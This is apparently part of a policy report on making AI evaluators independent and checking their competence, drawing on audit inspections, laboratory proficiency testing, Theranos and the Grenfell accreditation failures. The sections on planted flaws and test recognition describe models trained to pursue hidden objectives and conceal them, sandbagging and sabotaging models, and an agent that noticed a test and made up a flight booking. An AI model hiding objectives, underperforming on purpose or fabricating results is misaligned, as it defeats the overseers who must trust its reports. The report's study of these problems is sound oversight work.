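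Inspectors review audit firms with more than 100 public company clients every year and smaller firms every three years, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*. They choose some audits at random but most because they look risky. The main result is the deficiency rate, the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence to support its opinion. A company's accounts can be correct even if its audit was deficient. Because inspectors look for risky audits, the rate probably overstates how common poor audits are.

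The rates for the four largest firms, Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC, have changed a lot in a few years:

| Inspection year | Deficiency rate, four largest firms |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

Smaller firms have higher deficiency rates than the Big Four. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* reports 2025 rates of 34% for BDO and 33% for Grant Thornton, the next two largest firms. Across all inspected firms, the PCAOB reported a rate of 39% in 2024, down from 46% in 2023, so deficient audits are still not rare after more than two decades of inspections.

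The fall to 8% is surprising. *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), an article on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog, points out that improvement usually slows as a rate approaches zero, but this improvement sped up. Earlier trends implied a rate of 14% or 17%. The article expresses skepticism that audits improved so much and calls it odd that the PCAOB hasn't explained how they did.

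Inspectors may have become more lenient, because the PCAOB was under heavy political pressure at the time. In May 2025 the PCAOB Investor Advisory Group (2025) warned about a budget bill section that would have abolished the board and moved its work to the SEC. The board survived, but its chair, Erica Williams, was forced out that July. Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026) counts 28 completed cases over audit work in 2025 before Williams left and five afterwards. Canadian Accountant, a trade publication, reports that the board's budget fell by 9% and its staff by about 5%, and that the fee on companies and brokers fell by 18.4% to $306 million. A new chair, Jim Logothetis, took office in February 2026 and announced plans in June to overhaul inspections (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections*).

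This doesn't prove that inspectors went easy on the largest firms. They still found problems in a third of the BDO and Grant Thornton audits they examined, so they were still looking. But outsiders can't tell from the rate alone whether auditing got better or inspection got gentler. In Gujarat, by contrast, the colleges produced numbers that anyone could compare with the auditors' own.

### A clearinghouse and a pooled fund for AI

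Two proposals from the autumn of 2026 would take the choice of evaluator away from AI developers. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse*, a September 2026 Federation of American Scientists memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, calls for a federal clearinghouse that would oversee AI auditing firms, accredit those that meet minimum standards, help finance new ones, and act as a neutral intermediary that assigns auditors to audits. Developers that opted in would pay fees to support it.

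The clearinghouse's main weakness is that developers would choose whether to join. The factories in Gujarat could not return to their old auditor if they disliked the new one, but a developer that expected a bad result could stay out of the clearinghouse, and the developers most in need of scrutiny might be the most likely to do so. Membership would need to offer benefits such as eligibility for government contracts or cheaper insurance. Even then, a clearinghouse that relied on a few large members would have reason to keep them happy. Kalkar and colleagues see a similar weakness in the Oversight Board that reviews Meta's decisions on users' posts. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust for the board, but the board still depends on Meta for further money.

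Kalkar and colleagues want compulsory, sliding-scale fees instead. Their November paper describes a "fund administrator" that would collect the fees, choose the IVOs and pay them. Qualified IVOs would submit plans for each evaluation. A committee whose members serve fixed terms would check the plans for technical quality, security and expertise before comparing prices. If several IVOs were suitable, the committee would rotate among them or hold a competition. The developer could object only by documenting a conflict of interest or a missing qualification.

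The IVO would be paid for completing agreed stages of the work, whatever it concluded, with no bonus for finding more failures. Part of the fund would go into a reserve for repeating tests, and neither the developer nor the original evaluator could block its use.

This reserve is the closest thing in either proposal to the colleges' visits, but the administrator would release the money when documented risks or evidence called for it, whereas the colleges re-measured a random fifth of readings. A careless but plausible report might never give anyone a reason to look again. Kalkar and colleagues want an oversight body to review randomly chosen evaluations, but such reviews, like Medicare's observed inspections, are no substitute for repeating some of the tests. Setting aside part of the reserve for random retests would improve on this and cost little compared with the evaluations themselves.

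The two proposals also differ in who accredits auditors and who assigns them work. The clearinghouse would do both. If few auditors qualified, it might hesitate to remove a poor one that it needed, as OSHA did with UL. Kalkar and colleagues would have one body designate IVOs and a separately governed administrator assign them. The administrator would still sit inside the designating body, so the separation might be weaker in practice.

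Kalkar and colleagues cite the PCAOB as a model for their fund. The PCAOB is a good precedent for compulsory fees, but not for having someone other than the audited company choose the auditor. Their other example, drug approval, is closer to their proposal. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees toward the Food and Drug Administration's review of their products, and the agency uses its own reviewers.

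### Too few evaluators, and too few specialists

Random assignment was easy in Gujarat because 42 audit firms were working there in the first year and more wanted to join the experiment than it could use. AI has far fewer qualified evaluators. People who commented on NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem* (2024) said there weren't enough, and demand has grown since. If only two or three evaluators can test whether a model helps people make biological weapons, a developer can easily guess which one will be assigned.

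Although the shortage of evaluators weakens the case for assignment, assignment would help even with two evaluators, because a developer that can't choose between them can't reward the more lenient one. A funding pool could also increase the supply, because Kalkar and colleagues propose spending part of it on training and new entrants. It might attract evaluators such as METR, a nonprofit that refuses developers' money, if they considered a compulsory fee independent enough. The shortage is a good reason to introduce assignment gradually, beginning with kinds of testing that several organizations can already do.

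Assigning AI evaluators is harder than assigning pollution auditors. Measuring particles in smoke takes similar skills at every factory, but an expert in hacking may know little about biology. Kalkar and colleagues would therefore match evaluators to jobs by expertise, which gives the committee discretion it wouldn't have with a lottery. A reasonable compromise is to let the committee decide which evaluators are qualified for each kind of work, then choose among them at random.

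Evaluators also need time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments could last longer than a year where this takes a lot of work, as in financial auditing. An evaluator that stays for several years will find more but may grow too close to the developer, as PIP's auditors did. A fixed term of two or three years that neither side can extend seems about right.

### Letting a stranger into the laboratory

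Developers have a stronger argument for choosing their evaluators than Gujarat's factories did. A factory loses little when an auditor inspects its chimney, but a developer could lose a great deal if an evaluator leaked an unreleased model or its methods. A leaked model with dangerous capabilities could also harm people outside the company. An evaluator that works for several developers is also an attractive target for spies.

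These reasons justify strict security requirements, but not a veto for the developer. The body that designates evaluators could check their security before they join the list, and the evaluator could do the most sensitive work on the developer's computers. An earlier proposal, Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI*, would require strong internal security from any assessor paid from a shared fund.

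Developers may use security as a pretext for rejecting demanding evaluators. Kalkar and colleagues would send disputes over access to binding arbitration, but they admit that nobody has settled how much protection confidential information needs. Arbitration could also take weeks, which matters when developers release new models every few months. A developer should therefore have to raise security objections when an evaluator joins the list, and should not be able to raise them after learning who will test its model.

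### When someone captures the assigning body

If one body assigned evaluators to all developers, a developer that wanted lenient evaluations could try to influence that body, rather than its own evaluator as it must today. A politician could influence the body too. We can learn little about this danger from the Gujarat experiment because the researchers ran the lottery themselves, with money they had raised, for only two years. They warned that the results might weaken over time, for instance if the people doing the re-measurement began colluding with auditors.

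Garcia and Siegel Singh recognize the political side of the problem and write that recent Supreme Court decisions have made federal agencies less independent, but their clearinghouse would be federal. NetNewsLedger's *White House involvement raises questions about independence of U.S. AI testing* (2026) reported in November that the government's existing AI testing center had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing reports. A clearinghouse in the same position could keep assigning auditors while quietly favoring agreeable ones.

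The PCAOB's recent history casts some doubt on Kalkar and colleagues' suggestion that a body outside government may be better protected from political changes and budget cuts. The PCAOB is a nonprofit funded by compulsory fees, yet it lost its chair and part of its budget and was nearly abolished. A fund for AI evaluation would need similar public oversight, because nobody should collect compulsory fees without it, and that oversight would allow politicians to interfere.

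Assigning evaluators by lottery would help, because someone who captured the assigning body would have few individual decisions to influence. They would have to change the list of qualified evaluators instead, and outsiders could see this if the body published the list, its reasons for adding or removing anyone, and the result of each draw. A separate body should order the retests, so that a captured assigning body couldn't block them.

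## Clinical laboratories: proficiency testing and how it could work for AI evaluators

The colleges in Gujarat had to return to factories to check the auditors' readings. American regulators check medical laboratories more cheaply, through proficiency testing. Each laboratory tests samples that resemble patients' blood or urine, and an outside organization scores its answers. This checks the laboratory's results, whereas an inspector mostly sees its procedures.

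### How the law tests laboratories

Congress passed the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA) in 1988, after newspapers reported that overworked laboratories were misreading Pap smears, which look for early signs of cervical cancer. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) enforces the law, which covers almost every laboratory that tests Americans for medical purposes. Laboratories that do only the simplest tests are exempt from proficiency testing.

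For most tests on CMS's list, a private provider approved by CMS sends the laboratory five samples three times a year. The laboratory chooses and pays the provider, but federal rules fix the pass marks, so it gains little by shopping around. A blood glucose result must fall within 8% of the target, or within 6 milligrams per deciliter if that is wider. The laboratory needs acceptable results on four of the five samples, or on all five for blood groups, where one mistake could kill a patient. Reading Pap smears depends more on judgment, so each person who reads them takes an individual test of ten slides a year and needs 90% to pass.

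A provider can get the target value from a highly accurate reference method, but it often uses the average of all participating laboratories' results after removing extreme ones, or the average for laboratories with the same type of instrument. An average makes the target less certain because it depends on what most laboratories found.

A laboratory that fails once must find and correct the problem. If it fails the same test twice in a row, or in two rounds out of three, CMS can stop it from offering that test for at least six months. The first time this happens, CMS may order training instead. A suspended laboratory must pass two rounds in a row before it can offer the test again.

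The penalties for cheating are much harsher. Laboratories may not discuss their results before the deadline or send the samples to another laboratory. One that does so intentionally can lose its certificate for at least a year, and its owner and operator can be barred from running any laboratory for two years. CMS originally read the law as requiring revocation even when staff had sent a test sample out only because they routinely sent patients' samples elsewhere for confirmation. Congress gave the agency more discretion in 2012.

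### Why announced samples flatter a laboratory

Laboratories must handle proficiency testing samples as they would a patient's, with the usual staff, methods and number of repeats. But the staff know which samples are part of the test, so a technician can recalibrate the machine first or ask the best colleague to run them.

In a study published in 1985 for the Centers for Disease Control, Hugh Hansen, Samuel Caudill and Joe Boone had methadone clinics send prepared urine samples to 13 laboratories as if they came from patients, so the laboratories would not know they were being tested. On samples containing cocaine, the laboratories' error rates ranged from zero to 100%. The researchers concluded that laboratories took more care with samples they knew to be tests. The study predates CLIA and covers only drug screening, so the difference in care may be smaller today. Announced samples still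 show what a laboratory can do when it takes care, and a laboratory that fails them probably does worse on routine samples.

Another weakness of proficiency testing is that a laboratory can test the samples on a different machine from the one it uses for patients, as the case of the blood-testing company Theranos showed. Theranos said its own device, the Edison, could run tests on a few drops of blood. In October 2015 the *Wall Street Journal* reported, from company emails and former employees, that staff had run some proficiency samples on both the Edison and ordinary commercial machines. The results differed for vitamin D, two thyroid hormones and a marker for prostate cancer. The company's president, Ramesh Balwani, then told staff to stop running proficiency samples on the Edison and to report only the results from the commercial machines. Theranos denied breaking the rules and argued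 that its technology was unique, so there was no group of similar laboratories to compare it with.

Official findings support only part of this account. The SEC alleged in 2018 that Theranos's own device had run about 12 of the more than 200 tests on the company's menu, and that other companies' machines had run the rest. Theranos and its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, settled that case without admitting wrongdoing. CMS inspected the company's California laboratory in late 2015 and warned in January 2016 that the laboratory was putting patients in immediate jeopardy. That July, CMS revoked the laboratory's certificate and barred Holmes from owning or running a laboratory for two years. But the five most serious failures in the January letter concerned blood tests, the control of the laboratory's analyses, and its director, supervisors and staff. They did not include cheating on proficiency tests,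 so the evidence for that part of the account comes mainly from the emails and the employees.

An AI evaluator could do something similar by using its best staff and a large computing budget for a proficiency test, then a cheaper setup for clients. A scheme could discourage this by comparing the evaluator's logs from the test with logs from its paid work. Evaluators who invent their own tests could also make Theranos's argument that they have no peers. CLIA handles this fairly sensibly by requiring a laboratory to check a test's accuracy some other way at least twice a year if no scheme covers it.

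### Turning results into scores

CLIA asks only whether each result falls within fixed limits. Many schemes in other fields calculate a score that also shows how far off the result was:

z = (reported value − assigned value) / σ

The assigned value is the scheme's estimate of the right answer, and σ is the spread that the scheme allows, in the same units as the result. A score from −2 to 2 is satisfactory, a score of 3 or above or −3 or below is unsatisfactory, and anything in between is a warning.

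Suppose six AI evaluators test one frozen model, a version its developer has stopped changing. Each runs it on the same 200 tasks and reports the percentage it completed. The scheme uses the median, 43.5%, as the assigned value, with σ set in advance at 4 percentage points.

| Evaluator | Reported success rate | z |
|---|---|---|
| A | 41% | −0.6 |
| B | 42% | −0.4 |
| C | 43% | −0.1 |
| D | 44% | 0.1 |
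| E | 46% | 0.6 |
| F | 58% | 3.6 |

Evaluator F fails, but it would have passed if the scheme had used the average and standard deviation of the six results. These are 45.7% and 6.3 points, which would put F's z just under 2. An extreme result pulls the average toward itself and increases the standard deviation, and both effects bring its z closer to zero. Schemes therefore prefer medians and a σ chosen beforehand.

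Some of the differences could be luck, because a model can complete a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. If each task is an independent trial with a 43.5% chance of success, the standard error of one evaluator's result is √(0.435 × 0.565 / 200), or about 3.5 points. F is four standard errors from the median, so luck probably doesn't explain its result. But a competent evaluator could be 7 points out by luck alone, leaving only 1 point of the 8-point allowance for real mistakes. Luck matters less if the model always completes some tasks and never completes others, since all six evaluators use the same tasks.

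The median is uncertain too. ISO 13528, the international standard on the statistics of proficiency testing, gives a formula for estimating its uncertainty: 1.25 × s / √p, where p is the number of participants and s is a measure of spread that extreme results barely affect. One way to calculate s is to take each result's distance from the median, find the median of those distances (2 points here) and multiply it by 1.483, which gives about 3 points. The uncertainty is then 1.25 × 3 / √6, or about 1.5 points, which exceeds the standard's recommended maximum of 0.3σ, or 1.2 points.

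So this scheme is too small. With the same spread, it would need ten evaluators to bring the median's uncertainty below 1.2 points. To bring the random error in each result down to the same level, every evaluator would need to run about 1,700 tasks, or the original 200 nine times. F would still fail, with a z of about 3.4, if the scheme widened its allowance to reflect the median's uncertainty. The scheme's size matters more for evaluators near the limits.

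### What happened when AI institutes compared results

No proficiency scheme for AI evaluators exists yet. The closest trials come from a network of government AI institutes that was founded in 2024 and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). It has ten members, including the United States, the European Union and Japan, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

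In the first trial, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same open model, Llama 3.1 405B. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the results. On school mathematics problems, the institutes' scores differed by more than five percentage points, although all three had shown the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. They shared their code, read through the model's answers together, and traced the gap to different limits on answer length and differences in how their software picked out the final number. Singapore's score then rose from 89.9% to 96.2%, close to the American 96.4% and the British 94.8%.

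The British, Singaporean and American teams also disagreed on a reading test that includes unanswerable questions, scoring the model at 73.3, 77.5 and 82.7 respectively. No team had made a mistake here, but the American team had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent longer refining its instructions.

Sharing code made sense because the institutes were trying to learn from each other. In a proficiency test, it would have broken the rules, and Singapore's first score would have counted. A good scheme could score the original results and then ask participants to find out together why they differed.

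Singapore, Japan and Britain led a second exercise, which looked at how well models follow safety rules in different languages (NAAIMES, *Improving international testing of foundation AI models*, 2025). The third, in 2025, was the largest and tested agents. One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, *International Joint Testing Exercise*, 2026). Singapore ran all the main tests and the other institutes graded the results, so this part compared graders more than laboratories. Human graders sometimes disagreed about whether the same behavior was harmful. Two AI models also graded the results. Depending on the language, one disagreed with the human graders on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%.

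In the other part, the British, European and Australian institutes ran two open models on hacking challenges and varied one setting at a time. Changing the agent's instructions or removing one of its tools made no significant difference, but making the models' choices more random lowered one model's success rate. The choice of challenges mattered most. Luck mattered too, since each model succeeded on some attempts and failed on others for about half of the tasks in one set of 79.

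The exercise closest to a real laboratory comparison came in June 2026. Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026), in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents in Realistic Scenarios*, report how the Singaporean and Korean institutes each built their own testing system and ran the same three models on the same 12 office tasks. Each institute had designed six of the tasks. In one, an agent had to send meeting notes to an outside company without revealing that its own side was thinking of suing. Both institutes ran each task ten times per model and used the same AI model to grade the results against the same kind of detailed checklist. This table shows how often each model did everything correctly and safely:

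| Model | Singapore's tasks, run by Singapore | Singapore's tasks, run by Korea | Korea's tasks, run by Singapore | Korea's tasks, run by Korea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 16.7% | 15.0% | 21.4% | 20.0% |
| B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 36.4% | 31.7% |
| C | 23.3% | 26.7% | 19.2% | 18.3% |

Five of the six pairs agree to within five points, which is encouraging for systems that two teams built separately. The exception is model B on Singapore's tasks, where the 23-point gap would be unusual by chance. Both institutes found that model B almost never leaked anything on those tasks, but they disagreed about how often it finished the work correctly. On that measure alone, it ranked first in Singapore's runs and last in Korea's, so a buyer choosing the most capable of the three agents would have picked a different one depending on which institute ran the test.

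The cause is unclear because the two systems differed in several ways. Korea connected agents to some live services, while Singapore used imitations or local copies. An AI model played the user in both, but the agent reached it differently. The institutes also set different limits on how long an agent could work, and Singapore left out 17 runs of Korea's tasks that hit its limit. The institutes kept these differences deliberately to see the same problem under different conditions. To find the cause, they would have to swap one component at a time.

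Grading went better than in 2025. When people checked a sample of the AI grader's decisions, they agreed with 99.3% of those in Singapore's runs and 95.6% in Korea's. The tasks and models were different, so the comparison is rough, but the checklists probably helped. Their questions were narrow and factual, such as whether an email contained a password, rather than whether the agent had behaved safely.

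### Planting the answer

If the organizers of a proficiency scheme know what is in the sample, they can grade a laboratory without relying on other participants' results. For AI, researchers can create a known sample by training a model to have a particular flaw, then ask evaluators to find it.

*Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, published in March 2025 by Samuel Marks, colleagues at Anthropic and outside collaborators, describes a game of this kind. AI developers often train a model using a second program that scores its answers. The researchers gave a model documents describing 52 supposed quirks of these scoring programs, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. They trained the model to exploit these quirks for high scores, even when this made its answers worse, and to hide that it was doing so. Four teams then had three days to work out what was wrong with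 the model, without knowing how it had been trained.

The three teams that found the hidden objective could examine the model's internal workings and its training data. The fourth team, which failed, could only send the model questions, as an ordinary customer would. One team is too few to separate the effect of access from the team's skill, but a proficiency testing scheme that gave participants different access might end up scoring their access instead of their skill. The scheme should probably test evaluators with the access they normally get from developers, since an evaluator who does well with full access may find little with less.

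Researchers have since made more of these test items. *AuditBench* (2026) is a public collection of 56 models with hidden behaviors. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that an automated tester found 7 of 10 planted behaviors, which would be a useful minimum for human evaluators to beat. A scheme couldn't use a public collection for long because participants could study the answers. It would also have trouble keeping the difficulty constant between rounds, since audit success on *AuditBench* varied greatly with the method used to train the hidden behavior into the model.

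Some of the test models should have nothing wrong with them, because otherwise an evaluator could do well by flagging every model. Anthropic did this in a later game, with three models trained to sabotage its work and two harmless ones. False alarms are a problem, since Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, found that evaluators couldn't reliably tell models that were hiding abilities from models that weren't.

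Planted flaws have the same limitation as prepared blood samples, because they only show whether an evaluator can find the kinds of flaws the organizers thought to plant. A flaw that arises by accident in ordinary training could be easier or much harder to find.

### Skill in drawing out a model's abilities

A blood sample contains the same amount of glucose whoever tests it, but a model's success rate depends partly on the evaluator, who chooses the instructions, the tools and how long the model may work. Evaluators call this elicitation. An evaluator that does it badly may conclude that a dangerous model is harmless.

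This makes evaluator F's result of 58% hard to interpret. F might have counted half-finished tasks as successes, or it might have been the only one of the six to give the model suitable tools. Its score would be 3.6 in either case. A scheme that penalized F for good elicitation would encourage evaluators to aim for results close to everyone else's, which could lead them to miss dangerous abilities.

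NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises outside evaluators to grade answers the same way whenever they compare models. How they obtain the answers can depend on the purpose. An evaluator comparing how models respond to the same instructions should keep the instructions fixed, while one looking for the most a model can do should adapt the instructions to that model.

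A proficiency scheme could test these skills in separate exercises. To test grading, it could send every evaluator the same records of a model's work, for which a panel of experts had already settled the correct grades. The panel would need to write its rules carefully. In the trial by Baek and colleagues, an agent never opened the files that contained sensitive data. The AI grader called this safe, but the human grader said that the agent's ability to protect the data hadn't been tested. Both views are defensible, so the scheme would have to choose one beforehand.

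To test whether evaluators can run a procedure accurately, the scheme could fix the model, tasks, instructions and limits, and score the results with z scores. This would have caught the software differences of 2024. To test elicitation, the scheme could let evaluators choose their own methods within a fixed budget and score them against the highest result that another participant could reproduce. F would share its setup with the other participants. If they also got about 58% with it, the first five would be the ones that needed to improve their elicitation.

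### Models that recognize tests

A laboratory may take more care with a sample it recognizes as a test, but an AI model, unlike a sample, can also react to being tested. Seah and colleagues noticed agents that seemed to know they were in a simulation, at least twice with one model and five times with the other in English alone. One agent went along with a request to create a false identity while warning that such simulations should be used responsibly. In the Singaporean and Korean trial, this was rare and appeared only in a flight-booking task. When the booking site didn't open, one agent concluded that it was in a test environment and made up the reservation.

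Proficiency testing is badly suited to finding this problem. If a model behaves better whenever it detects signs of a test, all the evaluators may get similar results and earn excellent scores, although none has measured how the model behaves with real users. More realistic tests help, and both institutes added realism by filling the agents' folders with irrelevant files and using tools that companies use. But realism can be expensive, and connecting an agent to live services risks real damage. If the developer shares records of how customers' copies of the model behaved, comparing them with the test results would provide an independent check.

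### When every laboratory makes the same mistake

Agreement is also misleading when laboratories share a faulty method. In the 2025 hacking exercise, 4 of 10 attempts at one task failed because the instructions told the agent to use a file called "encrypt.txt" when the file was actually named "encrypt.py". Any evaluator using that task would have underestimated the model in the same way, and the median would have included the error. Singapore and Korea likewise used the same AI model as their grader, so their agreement is weak evidence that the grader was right, and the human checks are better evidence.

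Shared software and guidance will probably make evaluators' results agree more, which is mostly good but makes the errors they share harder to see. Medical schemes have the same problem when they compare laboratories only with others that use the same instrument, and the remedy is to check some samples with a more accurate method. AI evaluation has few such methods. Anyone can check whether a program runs, but there may be no more accurate way to check a judgment like "this model would not help much with an attack".

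Kalkar and colleagues therefore treat the competence of evaluators and the validity of methods as separate questions. They want research bodies to study whether a method supports the conclusions people draw from it, and evaluators to admit when no reliable method exists. A regulator that had only proficiency scores might learn that six evaluators were equally good at a test without learning whether the test predicts anything.

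### Who could run a scheme

Kalkar and colleagues propose proficiency testing for individual evaluators, run by independent providers that meet ISO/IEC 17043. Where feasible, the tests would be hidden in evaluators' ordinary work. In the 1985 drug study, clinics posed as normal customers. A developer would have to do the same for AI by ordering an evaluation of a model in which the scheme had planted a flaw. This would cost as much as a real evaluation, and an experienced evaluator might notice something odd. But even one hidden test every year or two would give evaluators a reason to treat each job as a possible test. If a central fund assigned the evaluators, it could place the order so the developer couldn't choose whom to test.

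The proficiency testing provider should not be an evaluator, or a standard setter that also sells assessments. Either would know the answers in advance, could design rounds that suited its own methods, and would be grading its competitors. Government institutes are better placed because they have already built shared tasks and compared their results. They would need to stop taking part in the rounds they organized. Some also work closely with developers, which might make them reluctant to plant a flaw that a developer's regular evaluator would miss.

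CLIA's penalties would work fairly well for AI evaluators. A laboratory that is bad at measuring glucose loses the right to run that test, and an evaluator that kept failing on biological risks could likewise lose only the right to assess those risks. The ban on sharing samples would matter more for AI, because few people evaluate AI and many of them know each other.

The small number of evaluators is also a good reason to begin with exercises that don't depend on the median. Even three evaluators can grade the same records or search for the same planted flaw, and each can be scored against a known answer. At first, the scheme could send results only to the evaluators and whoever accredits them, because an early failure may mean the exercise was badly designed. After several successful rounds, clients and the public should see the scores too.

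## Grenfell Tower and UKAS: who checks the accreditors

Proficiency scores are only useful if an accreditor acts on them. The United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS), Britain's national accreditor, overlooked a great deal before the Grenfell Tower fire. The fire, on 14 June 2017, spread rapidly over the outside of a London apartment block and killed 72 people. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *Phase 2 Report* (2024) found failures at every stage of checking the materials on such buildings. Manufacturers misled the market, a laboratory helped its clients through fire tests, and certifiers repeated claims they hadn't checked. UKAS had accredited both the laboratory and the main certifier.

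### How flammable panels got a certificate

The fire spread so fast mainly because of the cladding panels, which the French company Arconic sold as Reynobond 55 PE. Each panel had a 3-millimeter core of polyethylene, a plastic that burns readily, between two thin sheets of aluminum. Arconic had good test results from 1997, but they were for an older panel with a different core and coating. In July 2006 its British sales representative, Colin Southgate, admitted in an email to senior colleagues that the company had given customers certificates that didn't apply to the products it was selling. He worried that this was misleading the market.

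In January 2008 the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a commercial certifier of building products, certified Reynobond 55 PE cladding panels. Builders could rivet the panels flat to a frame or fold them into shallow boxes, called cassettes, and hang them on rails. Some BBA staff knew that the method of fixing could affect how a panel burned, but the BBA never asked for tests of the cassettes. It still certified that the panels "could be regarded as having a Class 0 surface", a British fire rating, whichever way builders fixed them. Grenfell Tower's panels were cassettes, and in 2014 Arconic, their manufacturer, sent the certificate to the tower's cladding contractor to support their use.

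The BBA checked even less before certifying K15, an insulation foam made by Kingspan. It had no test data for K15 when it issued the first certificate in 2008, and until December 2013 it accepted Kingspan's wording about fire. The first two versions of the certificate advised designers to consult Kingspan about using K15 on buildings over 18 meters tall, which let the manufacturer approve its own product. A second certifier, Local Authority Building Control, also accepted manufacturers' claims uncritically for K15 and for RS5000, the Celotex insulation used at Grenfell.

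The inquiry accepted that dishonest manufacturers had deceived both certifiers, but blamed the BBA's failures on "an ingrained willingness to cultivate customers". It thought similar problems were likely in certificates it hadn't examined, because the BBA always had to attract the companies it was supposed to scrutinize.

Even a more careful certifier would have been applying a poor standard. Class 0 relied on small-scale tests that couldn't show how a composite panel would behave on a tall building. The government received repeated warnings about this, and in 2001 it saw striking results from a large-scale test of panels with polyethylene cores. It didn't publish those results, and it kept Class 0 in its guidance until after the Grenfell fire.

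### The laboratory that developed the test

The Building Research Establishment (BRE), a government laboratory until it was privatized in 1997, wrote fire requirements and tested against them. It developed BS 8414, a large-scale test of a complete wall system, and published the criteria for passing. For many years it was the only organization in Britain that could run the test. Its staff also sat on standards committees and drafted changes to the government's fire safety guidance.

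After a Celotex wall failed in February 2014, the manager of BRE's test hall advised the company how to improve its next attempt. The second wall, in May, included magnesium oxide boards that BRE's reports omitted, although the manager knew about them. BRE had also advised Kingspan in 2004 how best to satisfy the criteria. When a wall containing K15 performed disastrously in 2007, BRE told Kingspan privately that the insulation had kept burning after the flame source was out. It agreed, as Kingspan wished, to report only that the wall as a whole had failed.

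BRE could have coached its clients even if someone else had written the test. The manager had received no training in impartiality, and BRE didn't properly check what clients had built in its hall. But because BRE had a monopoly, no rival could repeat a suspicious test, whereas other laboratories can repeat tests that use UL's standards.

BRE's record also gives little support to the idea that organizations write better standards when they learn from their own tests. BRE recognized by 1991 that small-scale tests were inadequate for cladding, but the inquiry found no evidence that it had told the government. After the 2001 test, it didn't clearly explain how dangerous the panels were. The government deserves some of the blame, because it later told BRE not to volunteer policy advice. An AI evaluator that discovers a flaw in a standard should therefore have a duty to report it, even if no client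 or government has paid for the advice.

### What UKAS missed

UKAS is a nonprofit funded mostly by fees from the organizations it accredits. It accredited the BBA under ISO/IEC 17065 and BRE's fire tests under ISO/IEC 17025. Its rules were sensible on paper. They required UKAS to visit every year and, at least once every four years, to review each accredited activity and have an assessor watch a live BS 8414 test.

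UKAS didn't follow them. It divided the BBA's work into 13 product categories but reviewed the one for walls and cladding only once between 2008 and 2016, in 2009. It planned to watch BRE carry out a BS 8414 test every year from 2011 to 2016, but the only such visit on record from 2008 onward was in 2016. On that visit, it found that BRE had no formal written procedure for the test.

When UKAS did review the BBA, it mostly looked at paperwork. It checked whether the BBA had followed the steps listed in its contracts, but Arconic's contract contained little more than headings such as "behaviour under fire". UKAS therefore couldn't tell what the BBA's staff were supposed to have done, or whether they had done it well. UKAS's technical committee on construction hadn't discussed fire testing since 2000.

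UKAS relied heavily on the honesty of the organizations it accredited, and it rarely visited them unannounced. In 2014 the BBA discovered a very serious misstatement about fire in the K15 certificate. It neither told UKAS nor put the error in the records that UKAS would see on its next visit. In 2012 UKAS threatened not to renew BRE's accreditation because of problems with its internal audits. UKAS recorded more audit problems in 2014 and 2015, but never made BRE find out why they kept recurring.

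An accreditor of AI evaluators could easily make the same mistakes. It might confirm that an evaluator has a written procedure for testing whether a model helps with hacking, without asking whether the procedure would find a dangerous model. To judge that, the accreditor needs people who could run the test themselves, and they should watch real evaluations.

### The visits after the fire

UKAS went back to the BBA to examine the Reynobond certificate in July and August 2017, after the fire and after someone had written to UKAS alleging that the BBA was incompetent. Even so, on the first visit the assessors required only two corrections, both of which the BBA had already arranged. They reported that suitable test data supported the certificate, and didn't notice that the original fire data covered only riveted panels.

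The lead assessor had worked on certification at the BBA until 2012, and the only UKAS review of cladding certificates, in 2009, had examined his own work. UKAS required only a two-year gap before an assessor could examine a former employer, so his five-year gap was enough. The inquiry called the choice unwise because the visits covered the certificate's whole history back to 2008. A rule for AI should depend on the period under review as well as on how long ago the assessor left. This matters because many of the people qualified to assess an AI evaluator have probably worked for it.

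UKAS had similar trouble with BRE. In October 2020 Kingspan withdrew several BS 8414 test reports because the K15 in those tests wasn't representative of what it sold. The trade press reported this within weeks, but UKAS did not notice until March 2021. Its fire testing specialist, John Leadbeater, then found weaknesses in BRE's records and internal audits, and suggested that UKAS might have grounds to suspend some of BRE's accreditation if the weaknesses recurred. BRE objected. UKAS replaced his report with a milder one without consulting him, then withdrew the milder one and deferred his criticisms to the next routine assessment. Leadbeater led that assessment a few months later and made many adverse findings.

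UKAS may have backed down out of deference to BRE, a respected laboratory. Competition for clients doesn't explain the decision, because BRE couldn't have moved to another national accreditor. In September 2017, a UKAS manager had warned that some accredited organizations might be showing a degree of arrogance in dismissing UKAS's findings.

UKAS also had few ways to put pressure on certifiers. It could suspend or withdraw accreditation, but it had no enforcement powers, and a certifier could choose to operate without it. UKAS didn't publish its reasons for a suspension because it thought its contracts required confidentiality. It has since changed its contracts to allow disclosure in cases of fraud or danger to health and safety. UKAS says it has learned important lessons from Grenfell and changed its assessments.

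### Whether the regulator should certify products

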